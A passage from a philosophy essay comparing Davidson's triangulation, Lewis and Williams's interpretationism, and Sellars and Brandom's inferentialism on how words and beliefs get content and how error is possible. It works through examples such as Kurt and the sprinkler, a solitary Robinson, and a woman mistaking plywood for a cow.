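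| Tuesday | Kurt is in the garden on a dry day | No | Right | Right | Right |
| Wednesday | Kurt is in the kitchen and rain runs down the window | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Thursday | Kurt is in the kitchen on a dry day and a sprinkler he can't see wets the window | Yes | **Wrong** | Right | Right |
| Friday | Kurt is in the garden on a dry day and watches the sprinkler | No | Right | **Wrong** | Right |

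If charity meant making Kurt right as often as possible, Helen would have to choose the third translation over the usual one, because it never makes him wrong and the first two each make him wrong once. On that translation, Kurt talks only about how things look and could never mistake a sprinkler for rain. Montminy notices that Robinson is likewise right every time if "There's a banana" is about whatever stimulations prompt him to accept it.

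Davidson came to insist, as Verheggen points out, that charity aims at "the intelligibility of the speaker, not sameness of belief". Helen therefore has to make sense of what else Kurt does. On Thursday he picks up an umbrella, opens the front door, sees the sprinkler, says "Es regnet nicht" and puts the umbrella back. That evening Helen, who has learned a little more German, asks him whether it rained in the afternoon, and he says no. If "Es regnet" meant that it looks like rain from here, he should say yes, because it did look like rain from the kitchen. It would also be odd to take an umbrella out just because of how the window looked.

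The usual translation makes sense of all this, but it implies that Kurt held one false sentence true. It wasn't raining near him on Thursday, so "Es regnet" was false, and in holding it true he falsely believed that it was raining. Helen can explain his mistake, since he couldn't see the sprinkler and water on that window had always been rain before. Ludwig describes an interpreter who reasons in the same way about a friend who says "Lo, a rabbit" on seeing a hedgehog. Taking "rabbit" to mean rabbit has always worked, and the friend can't see the animal's head from where he stands. The interpreter changes her theory least by deciding that he has made a mistake.

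Not every odd use of a word is a mistake. Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, imagines someone who insists on calling stools "chairs" even after people have pointed out that nobody else does. It would be perverse to say that he has false beliefs about stools, because he means something different by "chair". Kurt, by contrast, takes back what he said as soon as he sees the sprinkler. Radical interpretation therefore gives a fairly detailed account of what makes an utterance a mistake, based on the speaker's later behaviour as well as the cause of the utterance.

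### The common cause of one speaker's assents

Helen has been assuming that rain is the relevant cause, but low clouds, moving drops of water and patterns on Kurt's retinas also helped cause his assents on Monday and Wednesday. In a reply to two commentators, Ludwig says the difficulty lies in the step from "Kurt holds the sentence true when and only when such-and-such is the case" to "The sentence is true if and only if such-and-such is the case". Helen can fill in "such-and-such" in many ways, and each gives her a different theory to start from.

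Davidson's early answer was the "common cause" he recalls in a note to "Externalisms", meaning the cause common to one speaker's utterances. This raised Quine's question about which causes belong together. Kurt's saying "Es regnet" on both Monday and Wednesday doesn't answer it, because someone has to count his two utterances as the same response. Helen does so without noticing. The early account therefore depended on her sense of similarity, although Davidson had introduced her only as someone trying to find out what Kurt means.

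Davidson had not argued for choosing rain over patterns on the retina either. According to another note in "Externalisms", he "opted from the start" for distal causes when he adapted Quine's method, and emphasized the difference only later. In Verheggen's view, the interpreter has no distance problem, because she takes the speaker to be responding to the same things around them as she is. However, she still has to find out which aspects of those things matter.

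Helen can make some progress by comparing sentences. Someone who hears "Gavagai" once might take it to mean that something furry, four-legged or cute is going past. Verheggen explains that the interpreter narrows this down by noting how the speaker uses the word in many other situations and how it contrasts with his other words. If he has another word for furry things in general, "Gavagai" probably doesn't mean that. Sometimes only the speaker's other beliefs will help. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so the same object prompts a speaker's use of both names, yet he may be thrilled to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. An interpreter who gives both names the same meaning can't explain why he is thrilled.

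Davidson could say that any theories that remain are equally good ways of recording the same facts. Centigrade and Fahrenheit can record the same temperature with different numbers because numbers have more structure than temperatures. Similarly, Helen's language might have distinctions that Kurt's lacks, so that either of two sentences in her language could translate one of his equally well. Ludwig replies that Kurt's language may be as rich as Helen's. If he can draw every distinction she can, two theories that give his words different meanings can't both be right, even if both fit all his behaviour. Ludwig concludes that behaviour may not be enough to determine what a speaker means, and suggests letting the interpreter assume that the speaker is psychologically like her in certain respects.

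### Interpretable or interpreted?

The early account always included an interpreter as well as a speaker. In "Externalisms", Davidson treats Helen, Kurt and the rain as a case of triangulation in which both people have languages but don't yet understand each other. The question is whether Kurt's words need someone like Helen to mean anything, or whether she only helps us see what they already mean.

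According to Verheggen, Kathrin Glüer calls the radical interpreter a "dramatic device" that we can dismiss once the thought experiment is over. On this reading, Kurt's words mean what a good interpreter would take them to mean, even if no one ever interprets them. In *L'interprétationnisme radical*, Montminy (2005) argues that Davidson's reasoning supports at most a view of this kind, on which a creature has thoughts if and only if a fully informed interpreter could interpret them. In his earlier paper, he compares the view with the plausible claim that a surface is red only if a normal observer would judge it red in certain circumstances, which doesn't imply that anyone has ever looked at it.

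Verheggen thinks that Davidson always required actual interpretation. She argues that Helen couldn't isolate the relevant aspects of what Kurt is responding to just by watching him, so she would have to triangulate with him in language. Since Davidson studied interpretation to find out what meaning consists in, Verheggen concludes that speakers must themselves have triangulated to mean anything.

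Verheggen also points out that Davidson never announced a change of mind, though he could have done so when he described his lightning-made replica, which anyone could interpret. The example does show that Davidson didn't think being interpretable at a given moment was enough for having thoughts. But the history the replica lacks could be one of contact with rain rather than with people.

A compromise would require only that interpreters be available to the speaker. Montminy attributes this suggestion to John Heil and argues that it won't help Davidson. Robinson Crusoe, alone after the shipwreck, has no better access to interpreters than a man who has been alone on an island all his life. Yet Davidson would say that Crusoe has thoughts and the other man has none. The difference has to come from Crusoe's life before the shipwreck.

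### An unseen interpreter

We can test the two readings by putting Helen in a hidden cabin on the island where Montminy's Robinson has spent his whole life alone. He never sees or hears her. Like Montminy, we can suppose that Robinson has the verbal habits of an ordinary English speaker, however unlikely that is. When it rains, Robinson says "Rain" and brings his firewood inside. One morning, after a storm has passed, drops fall from the trees onto his roof. He says "Rain" and brings in the firewood. Then he looks up at a clear sky, says "No rain" and carries the wood out again.

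Helen can record Robinson's utterances of "Rain" much as she recorded Kurt's verdicts. She can also explain the morning after the storm in the same way, as a mistake that Robinson made because of a familiar sound and corrected when he saw the sky. She can't ask him anything, but she can experiment. While he sleeps, she could rig up a hose above the roof, or cover the roof with moss so that he can't hear the rain. This would let her find out whether the weather, the sound or the wet ground prompts him to say "Rain", and Robinson would still not be reacting to another creature. Verheggen's contrast between passive observation and linguistic triangulation leaves out experiments of this kind.

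On the first reading, if Helen's theory is the one a fully informed interpreter would choose, Robinson means rain by "Rain" and was briefly wrong about the weather. This would be true even if Helen had never come to the island. On the second reading, Helen's theory is a convenient way to describe and predict Robinson's behaviour, but he doesn't mean anything, so he hasn't made a mistake. Robinson behaves the same way on both readings, so Helen can't find out which is right by watching him longer.

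Verheggen would deny that Helen could complete her theory from the cabin. But Verheggen says the same about an interpreter who only watches Ludwig's two castaways, Robin and Friday. In a note to her reply to Ludwig, she calls this point "purely epistemic" and says that the pair may well have a language, although we couldn't know what it was without triangulating with them. If that is right, Helen's failure to understand Robinson from her cabin wouldn't show that he had no language. The case against his having one has to rest on Verheggen's separate argument that a solitary creature couldn't settle what its words mean.

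Suppose Helen comes out of the cabin and she and Robinson learn to talk. A year later, he tells her that the dripping trees once fooled him into thinking it was raining. On the first reading, he may be remembering a false belief. On the second, he is crediting his earlier self with a thought he couldn't have had. People sometimes make that mistake about their infancy, but Robinson was a grown man when he carried the firewood in and out, and his report fits what Helen saw him do. She seems to have no reason to disbelieve him unless she already accepts Davidson's argument.

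The demand that language be public doesn't give her one. Ludwig distinguishes two versions of this demand. The strong version says that any speaker could interpret any other speaker in any environment. The weak version says only that some speaker in some environment could interpret a given speaker correctly. He thinks the public character of language supports only the weak version. Robinson meets it if Helen, or anyone else, could come to understand him after landing on the island. Even the strong version requires only that others could interpret him, not that anyone has.

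Davidson also required a thinker to understand that it can be wrong. One of his arguments was that anyone who has beliefs can be surprised, and that being surprised involves realizing that something one believed was false. Montminy imagines that Robinson has often thrown stones into a pond and seen them sink. One winter day a stone bounces off the ice, and Robinson is startled. Montminy replies that if surprise is just being startled and changing one's mind, every believer may be capable of it, but it doesn't require the idea of false belief. If surprise does require that idea, we need a reason to think every believer is capable of it. Montminy adds that events like this could give Robinson the idea anyway. From her cabin Helen could see that Robinson was startled, and perhaps that he tested the ice with another stone, but she would have to interpret him to decide what he had understood.

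### Importing the interpreter's categories

Helen described the island in her own terms, choosing to consider rain, the sound on the roof and the wet ground because she could tell them apart and they mattered to her. Montminy says it is tempting to act as "transcendental observers" of Robinson, who point to the banana in their imaginations and say his word is about that. Helen may be doing the same thing, even though she is within the world, in a hidden cabin.

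The principle of charity even calls for her to do this. Montminy discusses the part of the principle that Davidson called correspondence, under which the interpreter assumes that a speaker is responding to the features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances. Helen would therefore say that Robinson is talking about rain and not about stimulations. But this only matches Robinson's words with hers, and Montminy's question about Friday's responses applies to Helen's responses too.

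Helen can at least correct her categories. "Water is falling nearby" was a natural way for her to describe what Kurt was responding to, but it failed on Friday, when he watched the sprinkler and said no. If Robinson grouped things in a way Helen had never thought of, her predictions would sometimes go wrong and she could try other groupings, but only ones she could think of. An interpreter with a keen sense of humidity might produce a different theory that predicted Robinson's behaviour just as well. A supporter of the first reading then has to say which interpreter counts, or accept that Robinson's words have no more content than the two theories share.

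Davidson's preference for participants over onlookers has some force here, since Kurt can correct Helen, but Robinson can't correct someone he doesn't know is there. Helen still has to interpret Kurt's corrections using her own categories, though. Verheggen similarly asks why an interpreter who projects her own meanings onto a speaker thinks she has got the speaker's meanings right, and how she settled the meanings of her own words in the first place.

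Another reply is that the fit between Helen's categories and human speakers is no accident. *Triangulation, Correlation, and Perception* (2005) argues that particular features of our perceptual apparatus help to constitute the content of what we say. If so, the way humans see and hear is part of what makes "rain" a word for rain, and Helen isn't bringing in something foreign when she relies on it. This reply helps Robinson as much as Kurt, because Robinson had human eyes and ears before Helen came.

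### What gives the interpreter's words their meaning?

Helen uses English sentences she already understands to tell us what Kurt means. Gauker objects that this leaves her own understanding unexplained. She knows that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining, but this helps her only because she knows what "It is raining" means. Saying that she thinks in an inner language that needs no interpreter would not explain how her thoughts get their content, and Gauker doubts that Davidson would accept it. Gauker isn't sure that Davidson ever considered how her thoughts get their content. This doubt fits Davidson's early papers better than his later ones, which offer triangulation as at least part of an answer.

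If every speaker needed an actual interpreter, interpreters would raise the same threat of regress as Duica's teachers. In "Externalisms", Davidson traces a child's teachers back through their own teachers to "a stage at which no one is more a teacher than another". He declines to speculate about how it all began, but he presumably meant that at this stage creatures became able to interpret one another together.

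Here too, Verheggen accepts that the account is circular, but she rejects the idea that one person could give another's words their meaning. In an earlier paper, she considered whether someone without the concept of objectivity could have a language because a partner who had the concept fixed her meanings for her. Verheggen concluded that she could not. The speaker must distinguish correct from incorrect uses herself ("No one else can do this for her"), because otherwise we can't tell her apart from an automaton.

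This answers the charge that Helen gives Kurt's words meanings of her own. But it also means that Helen couldn't give Robinson's words a meaning just by interpreting them. Whether he means anything depends on whether he can distinguish correct from incorrect uses himself, and Helen can at most help him learn to. Verheggen thinks he could learn this only with others. The method of radical interpretation doesn't show that, because Helen uses the same method whether the speaker learned to make the distinction from others or alone.

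The circularity matters less if we take the first reading. On that reading, Helen uses her own concepts to describe Kurt's mistake about the sprinkler, but her thoughts don't help determine what his words mean, just as a meteorologist's concepts don't help produce the storm she describes. But we then need to know what makes one interpretation of Kurt better than another, since we can no longer say that it is the one he and Helen settled on together.

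## Lewis and Williams: content from the best overall interpretation

David Lewis thought that one interpretation of a speaker could be the correct one even if nobody had ever interpreted him. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the light and sound that reach him, and how he would move in other circumstances. From this we have to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could do this in practice, and the all-knowing interpreter is only a way to make the question vivid. On his view, certain constraints belong to our ordinary idea of a person, and Karl believes whatever the interpretation that best satisfies them attributes to him.

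The paper began as a response to Davidson, as Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality*. Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences a speaker holds true, and Lewis thought this relied too heavily on language. He preferred to start with all of Karl's behaviour, giving speech no special status. Two constraints then determine what Karl believes and wants. His beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for his actions, and they must be roughly those we would have had with his evidence and upbringing, mistakes included.

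Lewis interprets Karl's words at a later step. Suppose Karl says "Ionlay!" when he sees a lion. For this to mean that a lion is present, Karl must want not to say it unless there is one, believe that the people he talks to want the same, come to believe that a lion is present when he hears the word, and so on. So for Lewis, the meaning of an observation sentence depends on a convention with other people, but the content of a belief does not. A man who had never met anyone could not have such a convention, but he could still believe that there was a lion in front of him. Davidson denied that such a man could have this belief.

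In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis gives other people a further role. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a certain number. If one calculator has a defect, the state may not function as usual, but we still say that the calculator has stored the number, because that is what the state does in others of the same model. Similarly, what Karl believes depends on the interpretation that works best overall for members of his kind. Karl need never have met these others, so the account also applies to Robinson, who is alone on his island but still human.

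### Why some contents are more eligible

In 1974 Lewis wrote that if someone proved that two very different interpretations could satisfy all his constraints perfectly, he would conclude that he had overlooked a constraint. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argues that far too many interpretations fit a person's evidence and behaviour, because a mistake in one part of an interpretation can make up for a mistake in another.

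Suppose the woman at the gate might be looking at a cow, or at a fake so good that she will never find out. Her evidence and behaviour are the same in both situations. On a sensible interpretation, she might give the cow situation a probability of 0.09 and a value of 10, and the fake situation a probability of 0.01 and a value of 0. (The remaining probability covers situations in which her evidence or behaviour is different.) A perverse interpretation swaps the two pairs of numbers, so that she thinks she is probably looking at a fake and is glad of it. Either way, the two situations have a total probability of 0.10 and an average value of (0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) ÷ 0.10 = 9. Lewis shows that only the total and the average affect which actions an interpretation makes reasonable, so both interpretations fit everything she does.

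Lewis's solution relies on some properties being more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really are alike in some respect. Physicists look for the perfectly natural properties, such as electric charge, and other properties are less natural. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it attributes thoughts about more natural properties, which Lewis calls more eligible.

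Lewis applies this to Kripke's rule-following puzzle. Kripke asked what makes it true that someone is adding and not "quadding", an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 for large ones. Lewis answers that "quadding is worse by a disjunction". A person can intend to quadd, but unless she does or thinks something that favours that interpretation, she counts as adding. By the same reasoning, a speaker would count as following a rule for using "cow" of cows alone, rather than of cows and good plywood copies, unless she did something to favour the second rule.

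Naturalness also helps to pick out objects. Lewis contrasts his cat Bruce with a cat-shaped region of miscellaneous matter that always follows a few steps behind. Bruce is easier to think about because density and chemical composition change abruptly where he ends. This partly answers Føllesdal, who doubted that causes could mark off objects. The cow ends where its flesh and hide end, so we have a reason not to count the grass as part of the object.

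### Three candidates for "That's a cow"

Lewis doesn't discuss triangulation in these papers, so the following application of his constraints and the comparison with Davidson are not his. Suppose the woman at the gate has always lived alone. When she sees a cow, she fetches a bucket and goes to milk it. If the cow walks behind a hedge, she follows it. When she sees the plywood, she also sets off with her bucket, but she turns back when she reaches it. We want to know what she believes as she sets off toward the plywood.

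| What she might believe | Fit with behaviour | Rationality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cow | Keeps it | Keeps it | Prefers it to the other two |
| My retinas have a pattern that a cow caused | Keeps it, if we change her desires | Removes it, if her evidence is about the field | Counts against it |
| There is a cow or a convincing fake | Keeps it, if we change her other beliefs | Keeps it | Removes it |

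Her behaviour seems to exclude both rivals to the cow, but we can save either one by attributing different desires or beliefs to her. She follows the cow behind the hedge, where it causes no pattern on her retinas, but perhaps she does so because she wants the pattern back. She turns back from the plywood, though it is a convincing fake, but perhaps she expected everything in the class of cows and fakes to give milk and has now found an exception.

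The argument from rationality against the retinal pattern is that she has never examined an eye, and it would be odd to carry a bucket across a field for the sake of a pattern on her own retinas. This assumes that her evidence is about what is in the field. If her evidence is about her retinas, it supports beliefs about her retinas. Lewis suggests that if "round things before the eyes" usually produce a state, we should interpret it as an experience of something round. But images on the retina cause the same state, and he doesn't defend choosing the distal cause.

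Rationality alone doesn't exclude the third candidate. If she had met only real cows, all of which gave milk, her evidence would support a generalization about cows and fakes as well as one about cows. Naturalness excludes it, because cows share their anatomy, diet and ancestry, while cows and plywood copies share little except how they look. Lewis doesn't treat naturalness as wholly separate from rationality, since he thinks a reasonable person expects nature to follow the more natural properties.

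Naturalness alone couldn't have picked out the cow. Lewis counts being spherical as about as natural as any property, so having a certain shape may well be more natural than being a cow. We exclude the shape because the woman loses interest in anything that has it but gives no milk. The constraints have to work together, but none requires anyone else to be in the field.

### Williams: perception first, then belief

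J. Robert G. Williams tries to supply what Lewis took for granted about evidence. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), a summary of his 2020 book of the same name, begins with a thermostat. A strip of two metals inside it bends as the room warms. The thermostat works properly only if each degree of bending results from a particular room temperature, so, according to Williams, the bent strip represents that temperature. Perceptual states get their content in roughly the same way. A state represents that something is so if its function in the creature's perceptual system is to occur in response to its being so.

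The account allows for error, because a part can have a function that it fails to perform. The farmer's automatic gate was faulty only relative to what the farmer wanted. For a part of an animal, Williams can appeal to natural selection, rather than to anyone's wants, to say what the part is supposed to do.

Williams doesn't extend this account to beliefs. In his example, Sally believes, on good evidence, that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, but it falls down. Her belief is false although nothing in her has malfunctioned. He therefore uses function to explain the content only of perceptions and of the states that direct bodily movements, and he uses interpretation to explain the content of beliefs. A state is the belief that there is a cow if it has that content on the interpretation that makes the creature most rational, given what it perceives and how it is disposed to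 act. Language forms a third layer, in which sentences get their content by convention from the beliefs people use them to express.

Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the second layer with a version of Sally who lived before there was language. An enemy throws a rock at her and she jumps aside. On one strange interpretation, she thought the rock was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and believed that jumping aside would bring it back. Those beliefs and desires fit together and explain the jump, but Williams rejects the interpretation because it makes her needlessly unreasonable. She perceived the rock coming towards her, which gave her a reason to believe that it was, and she had no reason to want to be hurt. Pautz points out in *Book Symposium* (2021) that Davidson's method couldn't attribute any beliefs to this Sally, because she has no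 sentences to hold true.

In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) accepts that an exact duplicate of Sally, formed by chance in a world without other living things, would not perceive anything in his sense, because its states would have no functions. Davidson said much the same about his own replica. But the duplicate, unlike Robinson, has no history of evolution or of regular contact with its surroundings.

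### Does function reach as far as the cow?

For his first layer, Williams relies on a theory by Karen Neander, which faces its own version of the distance problem. Garson illustrates the problem with toads in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* Certain cells in a toad's brain fire when a worm passes, and the toad snaps. The mechanism has the function of making these cells fire in response to worms, but it also has the function of making them fire in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, since it has always detected worms through those patterns.

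Neander adds what she calls the distality principle, which Mendelovici and Bourget explain in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*. If her theory allows several candidates in the causal chain, the state represents the most distant one. This is nearly the reverse of Davidson's rule, which picks the nearest cause that two creatures share. Neander doesn't need a second creature because she uses function to exclude remote causes. For example, a toad's visual system doesn't have the function of responding to the big bang. Function less clearly excludes the worm's hatching, since every worm a toad ever caught had hatched.

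Peter Schulte raises another difficulty. Suppose some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. Neander's principle seems to imply that the toad perceives potassium, though she thinks perception represents only surface properties such as colour and movement. Schulte relies instead on perceptual constancy, which excludes any single retinal image as what is represented. To exclude a long list of images joined by "or", he adds that a perception represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. Garson agrees with the result but thinks Schulte has simply stipulated it.

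Garson prefers Dretske's appeal to learning. Suppose a kangaroo rat that can already see and hear rattlesnakes learns to recognize their smell, which lengthens the list of stimulations that produce its inner state. Garson argues that no mechanism common to the species has the function of responding to that list, because each rat's list depends on what it has learned. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the rat learns. This improves on Dretske's version, but "a sign the rat has learned" still describes a stimulation. To get to the snake, Garson needs to say what the signs are signs of. He could reasonably say that rats evolved the ability to learn them because snakes kill rats.

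Function alone therefore doesn't settle whether a perception is about a distal or a proximal cause. We also need a rule that favours distant causes, less disjunctive ones, or whichever cause explains why the mechanism evolved. There are reasonable arguments for each of these rules, and none of them requires a second toad.

Even with such a rule, the first layer doesn't give the woman a thought about cows. Neander holds that the toad perceives something small and elongated moving in the direction of its length, not a worm or a meal. The woman would similarly perceive a large brown thing of a certain shape, which leaves the aspect problem to the second layer.

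Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks Williams makes too little use of perception. If someone sees two things as a metre apart and accepts what she sees, her thought could get its content from her perception. Williams replies that a perceptual state's function gives content to the state as a whole, but doesn't determine what its parts stand for. We can invent a relation that matches being a metre apart everywhere the perceiver and her ancestors have been, but differs elsewhere. He suspects that any state with the function of responding to the ordinary relation also has the function of responding to the invented one. To exclude the invented relation, he appeals again to naturalness. Unnatural properties make for bad explanations, so a creature that used them to explain what it saw would be less rational.

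### Natural by whose standards?

Davidson could object that naturalness is just similarity as we see it. He accused Burge and Kripke of assuming a standard of similarity that they should have explained, and Lewis may seem to have done the same on a larger scale.

Lewis denies that we make properties natural by taking an interest in them. Physicists discovered that neutrinos are not all alike, but they would have differed even if nobody had looked. The same reply works fairly well for the plywood cows. A woman who expects milk only from cows will get more milk for the same effort than one who expects it from both cows and fakes, regardless of which things an onlooker finds similar.

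This approach works less well for finer distinctions. According to Pautz, Lewis tried to measure the simplicity of a theory of meaning by the length of its definitions in a language with words only for fundamental properties. A definition of "cow" in terms of particles would be immensely long, and nobody has shown that it would be shorter than the definition of every rival we find bizarre. The approach also relies on our own standards of rationality. In 1974 Lewis admitted that charity relies on our opinion of what Karl, the person being interpreted, ought to believe, and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Williams says that to apply his theory to aliens we would need an account of alien rationality, which we don't have.

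However, Davidson's two observers seem to need naturalness as much as the solitary woman does. Lewis developed his view partly in response to an argument by Hilary Putnam. As Lewis reconstructs it, any statement we make to settle what our words refer to consists of more words, which we could reinterpret too. Lewis concluded that something other than our stipulations must limit what we refer to. The argument also threatens Verheggen's claim that speakers settle which similarities count by talking to each other. If A tells B that plywood doesn't count as a cow, a perverse interpreter can reinterpret "plywood" and "count" as well. If naturalness excludes the perverse interpretation of A and B, it should also exclude the perverse interpretation of the solitary woman.

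### Mistakes the creature doesn't notice

Davidson could also object that something isn't a mistake for the creature if it counts as one only according to a theory. Pautz gives the example of Sally, who has a brain state that, throughout her life, has occurred when she saw lions and has made her run. One day a pebble causes it, and she calmly reaches for the pebble. Because the best interpretation of her whole life pairs this state with lions, Williams's theory seems to imply that for a moment she believes there is a lion in front of her. Pautz finds this incredible, since nothing in Sally's experience or behaviour suggests such a belief. Davidson would probably compare her to the farmer's gate.

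A defender of Williams can give up this case, perhaps by interpreting Sally's overall condition at the time rather than each brain state separately, as Pautz suggests. The plywood cow is different because the woman responds to her mistake. She turns back, and the next time she sees a brown shape she may walk round to check it from the side before fetching the bucket. On an interpretation that makes her reasonable, she believed there was a cow, changed her mind because of what she found, and now thinks that some things look like cows but aren't.

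Davidson would reply that she must also understand that her beliefs can be false, and a belief about cows and their lookalikes doesn't amount to that. Williams thinks that creatures without language could in principle have very complex thoughts. He describes one that remembers each sheep entering a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh, because it wants exactly eleven. Pautz doubts that such creatures could believe that the Earth has at least 1,920,762,973 people, because nobody can describe behaviour that would support the interpretation. It is easier to describe a solitary woman who checks whether she was wrong. But an interpreter might explain everything she did as a change of mind about the cow, without attributing to her any thoughts about her own beliefs.

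On Lewis's and Williams's theories, a thinker can be wrong with or without a companion, because her belief is false if the world doesn't match the content that the best interpretation assigns to it. Williams discusses a case in which a demon with a tennis racquet secretly changes the direction of balls on a whim. The red balls Sally has seen happen to have turned upwards, so she concludes that all red balls do. She has reasoned well, but her conclusion is false, and she may never find out. A companion who watched the same balls would probably agree with her.

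## Sellars and Brandom: content from training and inference

For Lewis and Williams, the best interpretation determines what the woman at the gate believes. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) looked instead at what a speaker can do with a sentence after uttering it. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he treated an observation report as the product of two abilities. Robert Brandom, a younger colleague of Sellars at Pittsburgh, built a theory of language on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He explains its source in a later essay on Sellars.

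According to Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the woman's words have content only if she has two abilities. The first is to respond reliably. She tends to say "That's a cow" when a cow is in view and not otherwise, and training can give her this habit. The second is to reason with what she has said. She knows what follows from there being a cow, what would support it and what it rules out.

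### The parrot

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" only in front of red things, and it becomes as accurate as any person. Brandom says that it is still only making a noise, because it doesn't treat being red as implying being coloured, as following from being scarlet or as excluding being green. We can draw conclusions from the noise, as we do from a thermometer reading, but the parrot doesn't. Even a lump of iron responds differently to different surroundings, by rusting in some and not in others.

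A person can be in the parrot's position too. Brandom imagines being trained to sort pottery fragments into two piles. He says "ping" for Toltec fragments and "pong" for Aztec ones, and never makes a mistake, though he has no idea who the Toltecs or the Aztecs were. If his trainer told him to say "Toltec" and "Aztec" instead, he would sound like an archaeologist but understand no more than before.

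Davidson also denied that reacting appropriately amounts to judging, but he said little about what judging adds, except that it requires language and an awareness that one can be wrong. Brandom is more specific. On his view, the woman's training makes her say "That's a cow" as soon as she looks, without reasoning her way to it, but she has made a claim only because she could reason from it and give reasons for it.

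It follows that nobody could have a language made up entirely of observation reports. Davidson thought that a word like "guanaco" can get its content from other words, but that this dependence ends with words learned through direct exposure to things. Brandom thinks direct exposure is necessary but never enough, for "cow" as much as for "guanaco". A child can't learn one concept and then add a second, because having any concept requires having several.

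### Particles and vapour trails

A cloud chamber is a container of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail of droplets. Brandom describes a physicist who has used one for so long that she can report mu mesons (now called muons) on sight. The particle causes a hooked trail, the trail causes an image on her retinas, and the image causes her to speak. Her words correlate equally well with all three, so the distance problem arises for her as it does for the woman at the gate.

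Brandom argues that a physicist who says "mu meson" when she sees a hooked vapour trail is reporting a particle because of what her report commits her to. Calling something a mu meson commits her to its being much smaller than a finger, whereas calling it a hooked vapour trail does not. Someone who said "mu meson" on exactly the same occasions, but took it to follow that the thing was several centimetres long and made of droplets, would be reporting trails.

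Davidson's rule about causes doesn't give this result. If two physicists at the chamber both say "Mu meson", the nearest cause they share is the trail, or perhaps the light from it. Davidson could answer, as he could about the explosion on television, that his rule is for the sentences people learn first, and that nobody learns "mu meson" by having one pointed out. But Brandom's explanation works the same way for sentences learned early and late.

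We can apply it to "That's a cow". Suppose the woman has just said this, and then one of three things happens. The table shows what she would do in each case for various things she might have meant by the sentence, assuming she understood what she meant.

| What she might be reporting | She learns that it is a brown pony | She learns that it is brown plywood | It is a brown cow, but she shuts her eyes and someone asks if it is still there |
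|---|---|---|---|
| A cow | Takes it back | Takes it back | Yes |
| An animal | Stands by it | Takes it back | Yes |
| A brown surface | Stands by it | Stands by it | Yes |
| A cow or a plywood copy | Takes it back | Stands by it | Yes |
| A cow-like pattern on her retinas | Stands by it | Stands by it | No |

No two rows are the same, so her inferences can distinguish the cow from her retinas, the animal and the brown surface. The account therefore deals with both the aspect problem and the distance problem. It also explains why she is mistaken in calling the plywood a cow even before she discovers the mistake, provided that she already takes "cow" to imply "animal".

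However, the table depends on our already knowing what "pony", "plywood" and "still there" mean. Montminy's strange interpretation changed the meanings of all Robinson's words at once, so every inference that was good before is still good. If we reinterpreted the physicist's words in the same way, she would still be entitled to conclude that a mu meson is "smaller than a finger", though that phrase would now mean something else. Inference can settle what one word is about when the others are already settled, but it is less clear that it can settle them all together. Brandom might reply that once two interpretations agree about every response and every inference, there is no difference left to explain. That would be a reasonable position, but Davidson's opponents could take it too.

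### What a speaker falls back on

If a colleague asks the physicist how she knows that there was a mu meson, she can point to the hooked trail, from which both of them can infer the particle. In Brandom's view, this doesn't mean that she had been reporting the trail and had inferred the particle from it, because a person can offer a justification afterwards without having used it to reach her conclusion. She falls back on the trail as the safer report, since she is even more reliable about trails than about particles, and recognizing a trail takes less training.

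If the colleague doubts the trail as well, she can say that it *looks* as if there is a trail. Sellars explains this way of talking with a story about John, who works in a tie shop. When the owner puts in electric lights, John starts calling blue ties green. He discovers his mistake when he takes them outside, and learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Brandom's reading, John is showing that he is inclined to call the tie green without committing himself to that claim, rather than describing an inner object that really is green. He can't be wrong, because he hasn't claimed anything about the tie's colour.

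The woman at the gate can retreat in the same way. If asked whether she is sure, she might say "Well, there's something over there that looks like a cow", which commits her to there being an object but not a cow. She might then say "It looks as though there's a cow over there", which doesn't even commit her to there being an object. Neither answer is about her retinas. Davidson had worried that nerve endings are a more reliable cause of her words than the cow is. Brandom can accept that they are, because her cautious answers depend on how much she is willing to claim, not on how close the cause is to her body.

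Coates and de Vries (2010), in *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, argue that this misreads Sellars. On their reading, sentences about how things look are reports too, but at a different level from reports about physical objects. If they are right, the woman's last retreat is still a claim. This wouldn't support the view that nerve endings fix content, though, since John had to be able to call ties green before he could say they looked green.

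Sellars's own conditions for observational knowledge, as they describe them, are that the utterance is a reliable symptom of what it reports and that the speaker knows this. The parrot fails the second condition, as would a person who reported cows accurately without knowing that her reports were reliable. Sellars was stating a condition for knowledge, whereas Davidson thought that having any belief, even a false one, requires some grasp of how beliefs can be false.

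### Keeping track of a mistake

Brandom explains error in terms of how people keep track of one another's claims. Suppose A says "That's a cow" from the gate, while B stands behind the plywood looking at the struts. B counts A as committed to there being a cow, and so to there being an animal. He may also count her as entitled to say so, since the light is good and she is usually right about cows. But B won't commit himself to there being a cow, so he attributes to A a claim that he rejects.

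B can describe A's belief in two ways. "A believes that there's a cow in the field" puts it in terms she would accept. "A believes of that sheet of plywood that it's a cow" combines her claim with what B knows and she doesn't, which makes her mistake plain. Briscoe (2007) explains in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World* that Brandom uses this contrast to account for the difference between what someone takes to be so and what is so. A learns that she can be wrong by learning that other people can attribute claims to her without endorsing them, just as she can with their claims.

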